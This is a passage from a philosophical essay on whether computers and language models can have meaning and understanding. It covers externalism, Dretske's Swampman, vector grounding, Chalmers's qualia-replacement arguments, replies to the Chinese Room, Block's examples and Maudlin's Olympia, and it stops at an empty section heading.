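On this kind of theory, two systems that run the same program may differ in content. An example is two copies of a robot that reports kiwis. One patrols a forest in New Zealand. The other has always been in a warehouse, facing a screen that responds to its movements and sends its lens exactly the light that the first robot's lens receives in the forest. Both robots go through the same states and produce the same reports, but kiwis cause the forest robot's reports, while a computer that draws pictures causes the warehouse robot's.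 An externalist would say that only the forest robot has a state about kiwis, and that the corresponding state in the warehouse robot is about shapes on a screen, or perhaps about nothing.

Externalists have to explain which of a state's causes determine its meaning. A football in long grass at dusk might also trigger the robot's kiwi state. If the state represented whatever triggered it, it would mean "kiwi or football", and the robot could never mistake a football for a kiwi. Fodor wrote extensively on this problem in the 1980s and 1990s. Ned Block and others have combined the two families of theories, so that a state's meaning depends both on its role inside the system and on its connections to things outside.

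Some critics think that the right causal connections also remove the need for an interpreter. On their view, a photograph of Alan Turing is about Turing even if every viewer takes him for somebody else. If they are right, Searle was wrong to suppose that things without minds have only the meaning people give them. But a photograph does not understand whom it shows, so being about something without an interpreter is not enough for understanding.

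### The right history

Dretske chose among causes by looking at a state's history. He held that natural selection and learning produce states with genuine content. The robot's state would be about kiwis and not footballs if the robot had acquired it by learning to pick out kiwis, and the state would be in error when a football triggered it.

This excludes most machines. Dretske agreed with Searle that adding machines do not literally add, and that we do the adding with them. A machine built by people would at best be like Swampman, an imaginary being formed when lightning strikes a swamp and molecules happen to combine into an exact copy of you. Swampman would talk about hamburgers just as you do, but according to Dretske he would have no beliefs about them, because he has no past in which his states could have acquired their content. The encyclopedia compares such states to counterfeit money,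 which may look perfectly genuine but has the wrong origin.

If Dretske is right, no program can guarantee content, even one that specifies its inputs as kiwis or hamburgers. A program specifies what a system must do in given circumstances, and two systems can meet the same specification despite having very different histories. But a machine that learns might acquire the history that content requires, and the encyclopedia notes that Dretske's account seems to allow for this.

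Dretske's theory also conflicts with Searle's position. Swampman's brain has all the causal powers of yours, so if Swampman has no thoughts, no process in the brain is sufficient for intentionality, and the first of Searle's five propositions is false. On a historical theory, having a meaning is not a causal power, just as being genuine is not a causal power of a banknote.

Swampman could order a hamburger, notice that it was burned and send it back. If he nevertheless fails to understand the word "hamburger", his failure makes no difference to anything he can do, now or later. Many people will find that hard to accept about understanding. A defender of Dretske can accept it, but it seems a serious drawback of his solution to the problem of error.

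### What computation leaves to the environment

Chalmers concedes that knowledge, and on some views belief, depends partly on the environment. If someone knows that it is raining and we move her, without her noticing, to a place where it is dry, she no longer knows it, whatever computation is going on inside her. Computation fixes only the brain's internal contribution to such states. For a belief, this might be its narrow content, the part of its content that depends only on what is inside the believer, if there is such a part. In a note he added in 2011, Chalmers went further, saying he did not think computation alone could explain intentional states in general.

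He argues that none of this counts against artificial intelligence, because neuroscientists cannot deduce from a brain alone what its owner knows either. This is a good reply to anyone who demands more of a computer than of a brain. But it does not establish how large the internal contribution is, and if it were small, a program would fix little of what we ordinarily call understanding.

The two robots would give the same account of what a kiwi is and draw the same conclusions from hearing that one had escaped. If we carried the warehouse robot to the forest, it could start work at once. But the program doesn't determine which things the robot's states are about, or therefore whether its reports are true. In one sense that is a large gap, since to understand is to grasp what words or thoughts are about.

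An advocate of strong AI could reply that the program determines whether a system understands, while its surroundings determine what it understands. We often think about people this way. If two islands each had their own species of flightless bird, and people on both called theirs "kiwi", children on either island would understand the word, although they would mean different birds by it.

This seems right for systems that have some contact with the world. It is less convincing for a computer built with the right program already installed and switched on in a sealed vault. If Putnam was right about the brain in the vat, the computer's word "hamburger" does not refer to hamburgers, and it is hard to see what else the word could refer to. So an externalist should reject the claim that anything running the right program must understand, unless the program includes some connection to the world.

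However, understanding cannot require continual contact, since a prisoner who has not seen a hamburger for twenty years still understands the word. Perhaps this is because he could still recognize one, or because he once ate them. A program whose inputs begin at the lens can fix a system's ability to recognize a hamburger in ordinary conditions, but not whether the system has encountered one before.

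### Whether language models refer to anything

Language models have made this dispute less hypothetical, because many of them have learned only from text. In 1990 Harnad asked how a machine's symbols could mean anything except to the people who read them, and he called this the symbol grounding problem. He gave the example of someone trying to learn Chinese from only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, who would look up one string of shapes and find only more shapes. A language model calculates with vectors, lists of numbers that stand for pieces of text, but it seems to face much the same problem. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) named this version after the vectors.

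The final version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026) argues that the problem has a solution. On its account, a system's internal state refers to something in the world if it meets two conditions. It must carry information about that thing, and a process of selection must have given it the function of doing so. The information can reach the system indirectly. Most people who write about rain have experienced it, so patterns in their writing depend on the weather, and a model that learns those patterns is causally linked to the weather through them.

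Selection is the harder condition to meet, because a model first learns only to predict the next piece of text. But developers usually train it further on people's judgements of its answers. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine judges who compare pairs of answers and always prefer the more truthful one. Training would then reinforce internal states that helped the model give true answers, and whether an answer is true depends on more than words. Those states would have the function of tracking the facts. They would keep that function even when the model got something wrong, because a thing can have a function and fail to perform it.

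More tentatively, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that prediction alone may sometimes be enough. Their main example is Othello-GPT, a small model trained only to predict moves in written records of the board game Othello. Researchers found patterns inside the model that marked each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty". When they altered the pattern for one square, the model's predictions changed to match the altered board. This is good evidence that the model uses an internal record of the position. It is weaker evidence of reference to anything outside the text, because the position follows from the list of moves and the rules, and the model would have learned the same thing if nobody had ever played on a physical board. Coelho Mollo and Millière limit the argument to certain domains and note that games are unusually orderly.

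Their theory, like Dretske's, makes reference depend on history. If a random-number generator happened to produce exactly the numbers that define a trained model, the result would run the same program and give the same answers, but by their conditions its states would not refer to anything. So even if they are right about language models, a model's states refer because of its training, not because of the program that the training produced.

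Harnad was not persuaded by the first version, which he said he had only skimmed. In *Vector Grounding?* (2023) he agrees that most words can get their meaning indirectly, through other words. He reports that about 1,000 words would be enough to define all the rest in a dictionary. But a speaker must be able to recognize and handle the things those 1,000 words refer to, or the definitions are circular. People blind from birth can learn a good deal about colour from what others tell them, but only because they have already connected other words with things through touch, hearing and their other senses. Harnad thinks a language model that was also a robot might do the same.

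Coelho Mollo and Millière, in a later blog post about their paper, observe that people also learn about quarks and ancient cities only through testimony, instruments and books. They acknowledge that a text-only model differs substantially from people because it depends on such sources completely. But they deny that a body would be enough. If engineers merely attach a language model to a robot so that it can turn sentences into commands, the model's states acquire no new reference. This view is more demanding than the Robot Reply because it requires the robot's training to have shaped those states through success and failure in the world. They mention newer models, such as Google's Gemini Robotics, whose developers train sight, language and movement together.

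Harnad's circle is a problem for a learner who has to work out meanings from definitions. Coelho Mollo and Millière require only that the model have the right causal links and history, not that it work out meanings. So the circle does not refute their account of reference, though it may well be a reason to doubt that the words mean anything *to* the model, which is how Harnad puts the question.

Cojocariu (2023), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, objects to the condition of selection. (The journal dates the issue 2023, but the article responds to a 2025 version of the paper.) He argues that theories that derive content from selection became credible through cases like the frog. A frog whose eyes responded to shadows or pellets instead of flies went hungry, so the world did the selecting. With a language model, human judges do the selecting, and the model's connection to the world derives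 from theirs.

A model trained on human judgments is connected to the world through its judges, and an indirect connection is still a connection. Schoolchildren also acquire many of their beliefs by having teachers mark their answers. But the objection has some force when the judges are mistaken. If they all believe a falsehood, training rewards the model for repeating it, and it becomes unclear whether the function of its states is to track the facts or to track what the judges will accept. A robot that learns to pick up cups raises this doubt less, because whether it drops a cup does not depend on what anyone believes.

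*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what successful reference would achieve if it were not evidence of understanding. Coelho Mollo and Millière explicitly do not claim that language models understand anything. They say that having states that refer to the world may be a crucial step towards understanding but is probably not sufficient. A reader's comment on their post suggests why, pointing out that engineers also tune the internal states of automatic controllers to guide successful behaviour. An oven's controller may therefore have a state that is about the temperature, but it does not understand what heat is.

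## Whether the right causal organization is enough for understanding

A diner's surroundings may help determine what the words on a menu mean to her, but they cannot explain why she understands the menu and her chair does not. Her brain contributes something to that understanding. According to Chalmers, it contributes a causal organization, which a program can specify and other materials can share.

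### The argument for computational sufficiency

Chalmers calls his conclusion the thesis of computational sufficiency, which holds that there are computations whose every implementation has a mind. His argument comes to this:

1. Apart from what the environment contributes, most of a brain's mental properties are organizational invariants, so anything with the brain's causal topology has them too.
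2. Some combinatorial-state automaton specifies the brain's causal topology.
3. Anything that implements this automaton has that causal topology.
4. So anything that implements it has most of the brain's mental properties, apart from what the environment contributes.

The third premise is nearly true by definition, although the example of the two lamps showed that a simple processor may reproduce a network's pattern of dependence only from one completed round to the next. The second premise requires each part of the brain to have only finitely many states that affect the other parts. Voltages vary continuously, so the premise would be false if thought depended on their exact values. Chalmers replies that brains are too noisy for the tenth decimal place of a voltage to matter. A digital copy of someone's brain might not say exactly what she would say on a given occasion, but it would say something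 she might have said if the noise had been slightly different. That seems close enough, since her understanding of English does not depend on her choosing one remark over another.

The conclusion applies only to programs that copy a brain's organization in enough detail to capture what causes its behaviour. Schank's program for restaurant stories did not do this, so the argument gives no reason to think that it understood the stories. The argument also does not apply directly to language models.

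In his 2011 note, Chalmers added that the right computation is sufficient for a mind only under the actual laws of nature. He allowed that under other laws the same organization might exist without consciousness. Melnyk's version of strong AI was stronger because it covered every possible world. But Searle could hardly object that the weaker version is limited to the actual laws, because he presented his own claim that certain brain processes are sufficient for intentionality as an empirical fact about people and animals.

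### Understanding as a causal role

Most of the controversy is about the first premise. Chalmers defends it separately for psychological properties, such as belief and learning, which concern what a mind does, and for phenomenal properties, which concern what its experiences are like.

His account of psychological properties relies on the philosophers David Armstrong and David Lewis, who argued around 1970 that we define these properties by their causal roles. For example, remembering a telephone number is roughly being in a state that was caused by hearing or seeing the number and that lets you dial it later. A system with the same causal topology as yours has a state that plays the same role, so by this definition it remembers the number too.

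But a causal role may include physical effects, as the turnstile's role includes barring the way. Such a role is not an organizational invariant, so Armstrong and Lewis's definitions support Chalmers only if the roles consist of relations among a system's states, inputs and outputs, and require no particular physical effects.

Understanding a word seems to meet this condition fairly well. Someone who understands "hamburger" can tell from the story of the burned hamburger that the customer probably did not eat it, can explain what was wrong with it, and will be puzzled to hear that a vegetarian ordered two. These abilities mostly involve relating thoughts to other thoughts and to words. If understanding consists only of having such abilities, with suitable connections to the world, then the first premise is true of understanding.

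Searle thought a machine could have all the abilities that Chalmers uses to define understanding and still understand nothing. He would therefore reject the definition before Chalmers could draw any conclusion from it. Chalmers also has an argument about conscious experience that does not begin with a definition, which would be more useful against Searle.

### Replacing neurons

In 1980 Zenon Pylyshyn, a cognitive scientist, asked Searle to imagine chips gradually replacing the cells in your brain, each with the same inputs and outputs as the cell it replaced. Pylyshyn said you would probably go on talking exactly as you do now, but on Searle's view you would eventually stop meaning anything by your words.

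Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, turned this kind of example into an argument about qualia, the felt qualities of experience. Suppose a silicon copy of you with the same organization would have no experiences. Surgeons could turn you into that copy gradually. They replace one neuron with a chip that has tiny devices to convert chemical signals to digital ones and back. Then they replace a neighbouring neuron and connect the two chips directly, and continue until no neurons remain. Your behaviour never changes, because each chip does what its neuron did.

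Your experience must disappear somewhere along the way. It might vanish all at once when the surgeons replace a particular neuron, but then they could turn your experience on and off by swapping that one cell. Chalmers thinks this very unlikely, because none of the fundamental laws we know of has such sudden breaks. The alternative is that experience fades. Halfway through the replacement, you would praise the bright red and yellow uniforms at a basketball game while experiencing only a tepid pink. You would complain of a throbbing headache while feeling only a mild twinge. You would be perfectly rational but wrong about nearly everything you were experiencing.

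Searle described the halfway stage differently, imagining a patient who wants to cry out that he is going blind but hears his own voice say that he sees a red object. Chalmers replies that nothing in the patient's head could be the basis of this horrified thought. The remaining neurons are doing just what they did when he was enjoying the game, and Searle does not suppose that the chips are doing the thinking. This reply is convincing because, if brain processes produce thoughts, as Searle held, a new thought should require new activity in the brain.

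People can be wrong about their own experiences. Some blind patients, for example, insist that they can see. Chalmers answers that these patients' reasoning is impaired, whereas the patient with the chips reasons as well as he ever did. This difference is real, but it may not help as much as Chalmers hopes, because someone who distrusts everything the finished silicon copy says about its experiences will probably also distrust a patient whose reports come partly from silicon.

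### Dancing qualia

Even if fading is impossible, the silicon copy might have different experiences from yours, such as seeing blue where you see red. Gradual replacement would then raise no obvious problem, because patients partway through it could see intermediate colours and still be right about how vivid and varied their experiences were. Chalmers therefore gave a second argument to address this possibility.

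Suppose that you see red and your silicon copy sees blue. Between you is a series of patients with 10 per cent of their neurons replaced by silicon, then 20 per cent, and so on. Ten unnoticeable steps could not take us from red to blue, so some neighbouring pair must have noticeably different experiences. For simplicity, suppose that you are one of this pair and see red, and that the other, Bill, sees blue. Your brains differ only in one region, where you have neurons and Bill has silicon.

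Now suppose surgeons install a copy of Bill's silicon circuit in your head, next to the neurons that do the same job, and add a switch that determines which one controls the rest of your brain. When they flip the switch, you become physically almost the same as Bill, so the apple on your desk should turn from red to blue before your eyes. If they flip it back and forth, the colours will "dance". But both circuits send the same signals, so you will notice nothing. Chalmers finds it extremely implausible that a rational person who was paying attention could miss such a large change.

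He has the switch replace only a tenth of the brain because, if it replaced half, one might say that flipping it created a new person, who would naturally notice no change. He also admits some gaps. The argument does not rule out a change of shade too slight to notice, or a change at the edge of vision where nobody is attending. It also does not rule out a dependence on history, since the same person has the same past before and after the switch. Anyone who agrees with Dretske that Swampman has no thoughts can therefore accept everything that happens in the example.

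The claim that an unnoticed change would be absurd is the easiest to resist. Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, argues that if the signals returning to the front of the brain are exactly the same, it is not at all absurd for introspection to miss a real difference in experience. Harnad makes a closely related objection, that the setup guarantees the patient's report. Chalmers needs the general principle that rational and attentive people can notice significant changes in their experience. Ordinary life seems to confirm this only in cases where experience and functioning change together. Chalmers himself points out that both fade when we become drowsy. We cannot infer from such cases what we would notice if only the experience changed.

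Chalmers has a good reply. Without this principle, he argues, we could not trust our own experience either. The molecules in our neurons change constantly, so if experience depends on what carries out a function as well as on the function itself, the colours we experience might be changing now without our noticing. A critic could answer that only a change in one particular chemical process would matter, and that healthy brains keep that process constant. But this is only a bare possibility unless the critic can say which process it is and why it matters.

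The argument therefore makes it harder to deny that experience depends only on organization, but does not prove it. Chalmers claims no more than this. Even if experience does depend only on organization, it does not follow that a machine could be conscious. Mogensen notes in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that this principle could be true even if no system without neurons could be conscious, because the laws of nature might prevent any other material from having the required organization.

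How much this matters for understanding depends on whether understanding requires consciousness. If it does, the argument about the switch applies to understanding too, and has the same weakness. If it does not, we can consider Pylyshyn's patient without asking about colours. The patient can still explain every word he uses, correct his mistakes and learn new words from old ones. Anyone who says he no longer understands must hold that he has lost something that affects nothing he can do or feel.

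### Whose powers they are

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy combines this kind of replacement with the Chinese Room. In its thought experiment, a patient's neurons fail one by one, and surgeons replace each with an artificial neuron that Searle controls by radio. A light in his room comes on when a neuron receives a signal, and he follows rules for which switches to use in response. The patient speaks Chinese, but Searle does not. While only one neuron is artificial, Searle's ignorance of Chinese is no reason to doubt that the patient understands it. It is hard to see why his ignorance should become a reason once he controls all the neurons.

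The Systems Reply, which Searle called perhaps the most common reply, applies the same thought to the original room. It holds that the man is only a part of the system, like a computer's central processor, and that the whole system of man, rule books, notes and stored data understands Chinese. The man and the system do have different causal powers. The man can carry out any instructions in English, so with another book he would be playing chess or answering questions in Korean. He has the power to answer questions in Chinese about hamburgers only together with *this* book and his notes.

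Searle replied that he could memorize the books, do all the work in his head, and then leave the room and chat in Chinese outdoors. The whole system would be in him, and he still would not know the Chinese word for "hamburger".

This reply assumes that if something inside Searle understood Chinese, Searle would understand it. The philosopher Jack Copeland doubts this. Parts of our brains apparently solve tensor equations when we catch a cricket ball, though few of us could solve one, so a part of someone can have an ability that the person lacks. But Searle could say that those parts do not understand equations either, so the example does not show that a part can have understanding. Cole and Block offer a closer comparison with multiple personality. If Searle memorized the program, there might be two people in one head, one who spoke only English and one who spoke only Chinese.

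### Virtual minds

The Virtual Mind Reply holds that a running program may create a mind distinct from the man in the Chinese Room, the hardware and even the whole system. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Marvin Minsky suggested a version of this reply in 1980, as did Aaron Sloman and Monica Croucher.

Cole later gave it more support. He noticed that Searle says very little about the conversation in the room. Suppose the people outside ask, in Chinese, "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?" The answers will not give Searle's height or describe his breakfast, and his beliefs and memories will not affect them, apart from his knowledge of how to follow the rules. Suppose the same program also answers questions in Korean, and the one who answers in Korean has different memories and denies knowing any Chinese. One mind could not be both the Chinese speaker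 and the Korean speaker, so neither can simply be the system that produces both.

This shows that if anyone in the room understands Chinese, it is probably not Searle, but it does not show that anyone does. A novelist can write dialogue for two characters with incompatible beliefs, and we do not conclude that there are two extra minds in her study. An advocate of virtual minds might reply that the novelist understands what both characters say, whereas there is nobody else in the room to understand the Chinese. That is true, but it is consistent with Searle's view that nobody understands it.

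*Computation and Consciousness* (Maudlin, 1989) makes the point with a program that is supposed to produce a toothache and a man who carries it out by hand. Even people who believe in such a program would expect it to produce a pain that was not the man's. So the fact that he feels no pain is not evidence against them, and his ignorance of Chinese is likewise not evidence against a program for understanding it. Roger Penrose, a mathematical physicist, however, imagines the room expanded to the size of India, with the inhabitants doing the processing, and thinks it very implausible that carrying out an algorithm could produce an understanding that did not affect the consciousness of whoever carried it out.

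Chalmers explains why the operator would not share the system's mental states. The operator, like the single demon at the end of Chalmers's series of replacements, is only a causal facilitator. Even if the system is inside the demon's head, the demon need not share the system's experiences, just as it need not share the experiences of an ant that crawled in there.

This answers the charge that the operator ought to understand Chinese if anything does. To conclude that the system understands it, Chalmers needs his first premise, that understanding depends only on organization. His reason for thinking that the mind survives as the demons take over is the replacement argument again, so it is no stronger here than before. Searle has to assume either that any understanding in the system would be the operator's or that nothing else there could have any. His example establishes neither assumption,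 since it shows only that the operator does not know what the characters mean.

### A table of answers

If organization matters, there should be cases in which two systems behave alike but only one has a mind. Block described such a case in 1981. His machine has a giant lookup table containing a sensible reply to every possible conversation up to a certain length. When someone types a question, the machine looks up the conversation so far and prints the stored reply without working anything out.

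Such a table would have to be enormous. If the conversation has twenty questions and each could be any of 10,000 sentences, there are 10,000^20, or 10^80, possible conversations, which is roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. But its size is only a practical obstacle, and it would be odd if the machine failed to understand Chinese only because there was not enough room for the table.

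Block's table counts against behaviourism and against the view that passing Turing's test, in which a computer tries to seem human in conversation, is enough for having a mind. Those who accept the test can reply that the machine does understand, or that no machine so inefficient could ever exist. Chalmers does not need either reply, because he agrees that behaviour may not be enough. He mentions Block's tables as a reason to base artificial intelligence on causal organization instead. The machine does run a program, but strong AI requires only that some program with the right outputs produce a mind, not that every such program do so.

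He can say this only because his automata have parts. If having a mind depended only on implementing an unstructured automaton, the table would have one as long as it kept a record of the conversation, just as a list of inputs was enough to implement the table of odd and even. A combinatorial-state automaton modelled on a Chinese speaker's brain has billions of components that affect one another, and nothing in the table corresponds to them.

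### A nation of telephone callers

Block's other example, from 1978, is a system with the right organization but made of unlikely materials. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, every citizen of China receives a list of phone numbers. Certain people start by calling the numbers on their lists, and anyone whose phone rings then calls the numbers on their own list, without needing to say anything. The lists are arranged so that the calls follow the same pattern as neurons firing in the brain of someone in pain. It seems bizarre that the nation could be in pain when none of its citizens is.

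In a 1961 Soviet story by Anatoly Mickevich, 1,400 mathematics students sit in a stadium and pass binary numbers to one another for four hours. The next day they learn that they translated a sentence from Portuguese into Russian. The hero concludes that even a machine's most perfect simulation of thinking is not thinking.

Block's rule is too simple to reproduce the organization of a brain. A neuron does not usually fire whenever one of its neighbours does. It adds up signals from many of them, some of which make it less likely to fire. If every ring led to a round of calls, a few calls at the start would soon have almost everyone phoning. The citizens would need a rule more like "call the numbers on your list if at least thirty people ring you within a minute", with some exceptions. There are also too few citizens, since a brain has about 10^11 neurons and each of 1.4 billion people would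 have to do the work of about seventy. These details can be corrected, but they suggest that when we find it obvious that the nation has no mind, we may be picturing something much simpler than a brain.

Chalmers replies that a mass of neurons is conscious, even though that seems equally strange. He adds that replacing a brain's neurons with people one at a time would turn it into the nation, so anyone who denies that the nation has experience must accept that experience fades during the replacement. Cole reverses the example by imagining that each of his own neurons is conscious and wrongly finds it incredible that together they could understand English.

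These replies greatly weaken the example as an objection, but they do not show that the nation has a mind. If the theory specifies only coarse roles, such as those of beliefs and desires, a functionalist may also deny that the nation has one. The philosopher Andy Clark follows William Lycan in allowing that a system may lack experience when its functional units are too large. He concludes that the roles that matter are much finer, perhaps those of units in a neural network. But a functionalist cannot use this reply if the people stand in for neurons at that level of detail.

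### Olympia

Maudlin gives no weight to the strangeness of water pipes or old beer cans, because he has no idea how either pulses of water or impulses in neurons could give rise to toothaches. He argues instead that a computational theory of consciousness contradicts itself when combined with a modest assumption about experience.

Maudlin assumes that what someone experiences during a period depends only on the physical activity in that period. So placing an object nearby that does nothing and touches nothing cannot give anyone a toothache or take one away. He adds two claims that he thinks any computational theory must make: that there is a program such that anything running it on a certain input has a certain experience, and that nothing has experiences unless it is performing a nontrivial computation.

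He then builds a machine that runs the program while doing almost nothing. We can build a small version for the table of odd and even. Suppose we know that the digits will be 1, 0, 1. A device that prints 1, 1, 0 will give the right outputs, but it would print the same thing whatever digits arrived, so it is not checking anything. Now put three real checkers next to it, each stopped in the state that a checker would have reached by that step:

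| Step | Expected digit | Device prints | State of the idle checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | A |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | B |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | B |

If an unexpected digit arrives, the checker for that step starts up and the device shuts down. For example, if the second digit is 1 instead of 0, the second checker goes from B to A, prints 0, and handles everything that follows. The combined machine would therefore respond correctly to any series of digits, but if the digits are 1, 0, 1, the checkers never move.

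Maudlin's machine, Olympia, works in the same way. He starts with a clockwork computer called Klara, which stores its data in water troughs, full for 1 and empty for 0. He rearranges the troughs in the order Klara would visit them on one particular run and links troughs that represent the same place with pipes. A simple arm can then move along the row and fill or empty each trough as Klara would. He also puts a float and a copy of Klara with a block in its gears beside each trough. If the water is not at the expected level, the float moves, a chain pulls out the block, and that copy takes over.

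Let Klara's program be one that supposedly produces a toothache. Olympia runs the program, because she would respond correctly whatever the troughs contained, so she has a toothache. Now suppose someone slips a thin piece of metal between the gears of each idle copy, without its touching them. The copies would jam if they were needed, so Olympia no longer runs the program, and the toothache should be gone. But because the copies are not needed, the arm moves and the water flows exactly as before, and by Maudlin's assumption the experience must be the same too.

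One can reject Maudlin's assumption and say that unused possibilities matter to experience. He thinks the consequence would be hard to accept. If two recordings of someone's brain showed exactly the same neurons firing at the same times, we would have to allow that she might have been conscious only during the first, because an idle connection was cut before the second.

It is also an awkward claim for someone who relies on the dancing qualia argument. Suppose we slid the pieces of metal in and out during the run. According to the computational theory, Olympia's toothache would come and go, yet her behavior would stay the same. Chalmers could reply that with the metal in place she is no longer a rational system with working judgment, since she could not respond properly to anything unexpected, and so his principle about noticing would not apply. But it is hard to believe that metal that touches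 nothing could take away her toothache.

Other replies revise the notion of computation. *Conscious Computations* argues that Maudlin confuses an algorithm for a function with the actual computations. This distinction is close to Schweizer's between a complete formalism and a single performance. If experience depended only on the performance, the pieces of metal would make no difference. But the arm, which goes through the steps by itself, would then have a toothache without responding to anything.

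Klein (2008), in *Dispositional implementation solves the superfluous structure problem*, proposes that computing depends entirely on changes in the intrinsic properties of the material that does it. On this view, computation does not need idle machinery, so jamming that machinery cannot stop an ongoing computation. *Olympia and Other O-Machines* allows that Olympia computes but classes her with Turing's O-machines, which can obtain answers from an "oracle" without working them out. This classification depends on where one could intervene in a machine's basic operations. A machine that replays a prepared series of changes differs in this respect from an ordinary Turing machine, even if it would respond to unexpected events in the same way.

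Maudlin suggests a further condition, that a system's activity must directly support the counterfactuals that make up its program. Klara meets this condition because the gears that produce her actual responses would also have produced the others. Olympia does not, because the arm produces her actual responses and the idle copies would have produced the rest. Chalmers suggests that a single uniform mechanism should lie behind every transition, which would probably exclude Olympia too. Either condition would save the thesis that some computations are sufficient for a mind, but only by requiring more of an implementation than the right responses to every input.

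The Olympia case may bear on understanding, even though understanding depends on what a speaker could have said as well as on what she did say. Maudlin concedes that understanding is more a matter of dispositions than a toothache is, but points out that people also exercise it on particular occasions. Suppose an actor who knows no Chinese reads one side of a conversation from a script, while a Chinese speaker sleeps in the next room, ready to be woken if the other person departs from the script. The other person never does, so the speaker stays asleep. The pair could have handled any question, so in one sense they could converse in Chinese. But the answers came from the script, and neither of them understood the questions when they were asked.

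## Whether understanding needs powers specific to brains

An actor reading from a script can give the right answers without understanding them. Chalmers would say the actor lacks the right causal organization. Searle thought a system might have that organization and still understand nothing, because it lacked causal powers that brains have. He called his view of the mind biological naturalism.

### Biological naturalism

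On this view, mental states are biological phenomena, like digestion. In a 1982 exchange with Dennett in The New York Review of Books, Searle wrote that the brain both causes and realizes mental states, meaning that they are real features of the brain at a higher level than the single neuron. He compared them to the liquidity of water, which results from how its molecules behave even though no single molecule is liquid.

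The comparison with liquidity fits his position well. Mercury and alcohol are liquids, so liquidity does not require water's chemistry, but a computer model of water does not flow. If understanding is like liquidity, many materials could produce it, but running a program could never be enough to guarantee it. Like the comparison with a simulated storm, this argument assumes that understanding is not an organizational invariant.

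Searle's biological naturalism allows that a system without neurons might be conscious. The biologist John Maynard Smith took Searle to believe that a computer could not be conscious because it was made of transistors and not neurons. Searle denied this in a 1990 letter to The New York Review of Books, writing that another system might use "a different medium altogether". Whitmer, in *Intentionality, Artificial Intelligence and the Causal Powers of the Brain*, quotes him as saying that the electrical properties of a computer might reproduce some of the brain's powers. Searle also described the idea that silicon could replace damaged brain tissue and preserve intentionality as "a testable empirical claim".

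### Equal in which respects

Searle's fourth proposition was that anything able to produce intentionality must have causal powers equal to the brain's. "Equal" could mean equal in every respect, or only sufficient to produce a mind.

A machine does not need to match the brain in every respect to think. For example, a brain can be food for a lion, but no one would require this of a thinking machine. Searle held that some animals have minds, but a dog's brain cannot do everything a human brain can. If a mind required all the powers of a human brain, dogs would not have minds.

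In his 1990 letter Searle compared thinking machines to aeroplanes, which need no feathers but must share with birds the capacity to overcome gravity. An aircraft that weighs 10,000 newtons, or about a tonne, needs an equal upward force to stay level. A wing, a rotor or a balloon can provide it without doing anything else that a bird's wing does. "Equal causal powers" makes sense only as a threshold that a system has to reach.

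The causal power a system needs depends on what it has to produce. A dog's brain has enough power to produce hunger and sight, which on Searle's view are mental states, but not enough to produce an understanding of Chinese. So even if we found out what it takes to have a mind at all, we might not know what it takes to understand a language.

The comparison with flight also shows that Searle's account lacks a threshold we can use to test machines. We can state the threshold for flight in newtons, without mentioning flight, and check before takeoff whether an engine and wing will reach it. Searle's threshold is simply whatever is enough to cause understanding, which does not help us decide which machines reach it.

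### Which powers matter

In 1980, Searle tried to make strong AI look odd by comparing cognition with biological processes such as photosynthesis, digestion and lactation. According to strong AI, he wrote, cognition is the only one of these that does not depend on its biochemistry. Pylyshyn replied that lactation was a poor comparison because its product is a substance, milk, which we identify by its physical and chemical properties. He asked whether Searle thought the brain secretes intentionality, so that a chemical test of brain tissue could measure it.

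Dennett made a similar joke in 1982 about a "marvelous fluid". Searle replied that intentionality, like liquidity, is not a juice that something secretes. That answers the joke, but not Pylyshyn's other question about the level at which the right kind of stuff is found. It might be whole neurons, protein molecules or carbon atoms, and Searle did not say which.

Pylyshyn also noted that the man in the Chinese Room has a brain made of the right stuff and still does not understand Chinese. Searle could reply that he meant particular brain processes, not brain tissue in general. But the brains of English and Chinese speakers contain the same chemicals, so the difference in what they know must depend largely on how their neurons are connected. Chemistry may be necessary for understanding anything, but it does not explain why someone understands Chinese and not English.

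Dennett thought that if Searle's extra powers don't show up in behaviour, they must either have effects that instruments could detect inside the brain or be non-physical. Searle replied that a steam locomotive and an electric one can pull the same train at the same speed, although they work on different principles. He was right that identical behaviour can have different causes. But we can tell a steam locomotive from an electric one by looking inside, whereas we would not know what to look for in a computer to tell whether it had the extra powers.

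Maynard Smith asked what consciousness could depend on, since Searle denied that it depends on either what the units are made of or how they are arranged. It could depend on both together. The teeth of a saw have to be arranged in a row, and they also have to be hard. Steel or flint teeth will cut wood, but woollen ones will not. Searle could say that a mind likewise needs the right arrangement of units that have some further property, which neurons have and transistors may or may not have. His position is therefore consistent, but he still has to say which property of the units corresponds to hardness.

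In the 1988 paper in which she found a "toehold" of meaning in programs, Boden thought that psychologists care about the chemistry of neurons because it explains how neurons carry information. For example, pumps in a neuron's membrane move sodium out of the cell, which enables the cell to send a signal along its length. If another mechanism could send the same signals, the sodium would not matter. She added that intuition should not make us favour protein over silicon, since it is not obvious that either could think. Searle seems to have gone some way towards her view in his 1983 book *Intentionality*, where he allowed that one might be able to describe how the brain realizes intentional states at a much higher functional level than the biochemistry of particular neurons.

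Searle's later example of cocaine suggests the opposite. In the 1990 letter he wrote that the drug interferes with the reabsorption of norepinephrine, a chemical that carries signals between neurons. He then imagined beer cans arranged like synapses and bombarded with ping-pong balls in the same pattern as the norepinephrine. No neurobiologist, he wrote, seriously believes that the cans would feel high. He is probably right that none does, but on Boden's account, cocaine affects us because it changes how long one cell's signal acts on another, and the ping-pong balls could reproduce that change. Searle relies on our finding the result incredible, as he did with the water pipes. His example also concerns a feeling rather than understanding.

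Whitmer, who agreed with Searle, tried to say which causal powers matter. He assumed that anything with the same causal powers as a human brain can have intentional states, and that something has those powers only if its parts work in the same way as the brain's, or in an analogous way. Since the brain's parts interact by electrochemical currents, he concluded that an artificial brain will have our intentional states only if its parts interact electrically in an analogous way. This does not follow, because his assumptions leave open whether something without the brain's causal powers could also have those states. Similarly, anything that flapped its wings exactly as a bird does would fly, but aeroplanes fly without flapping.

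### Haugeland's demon

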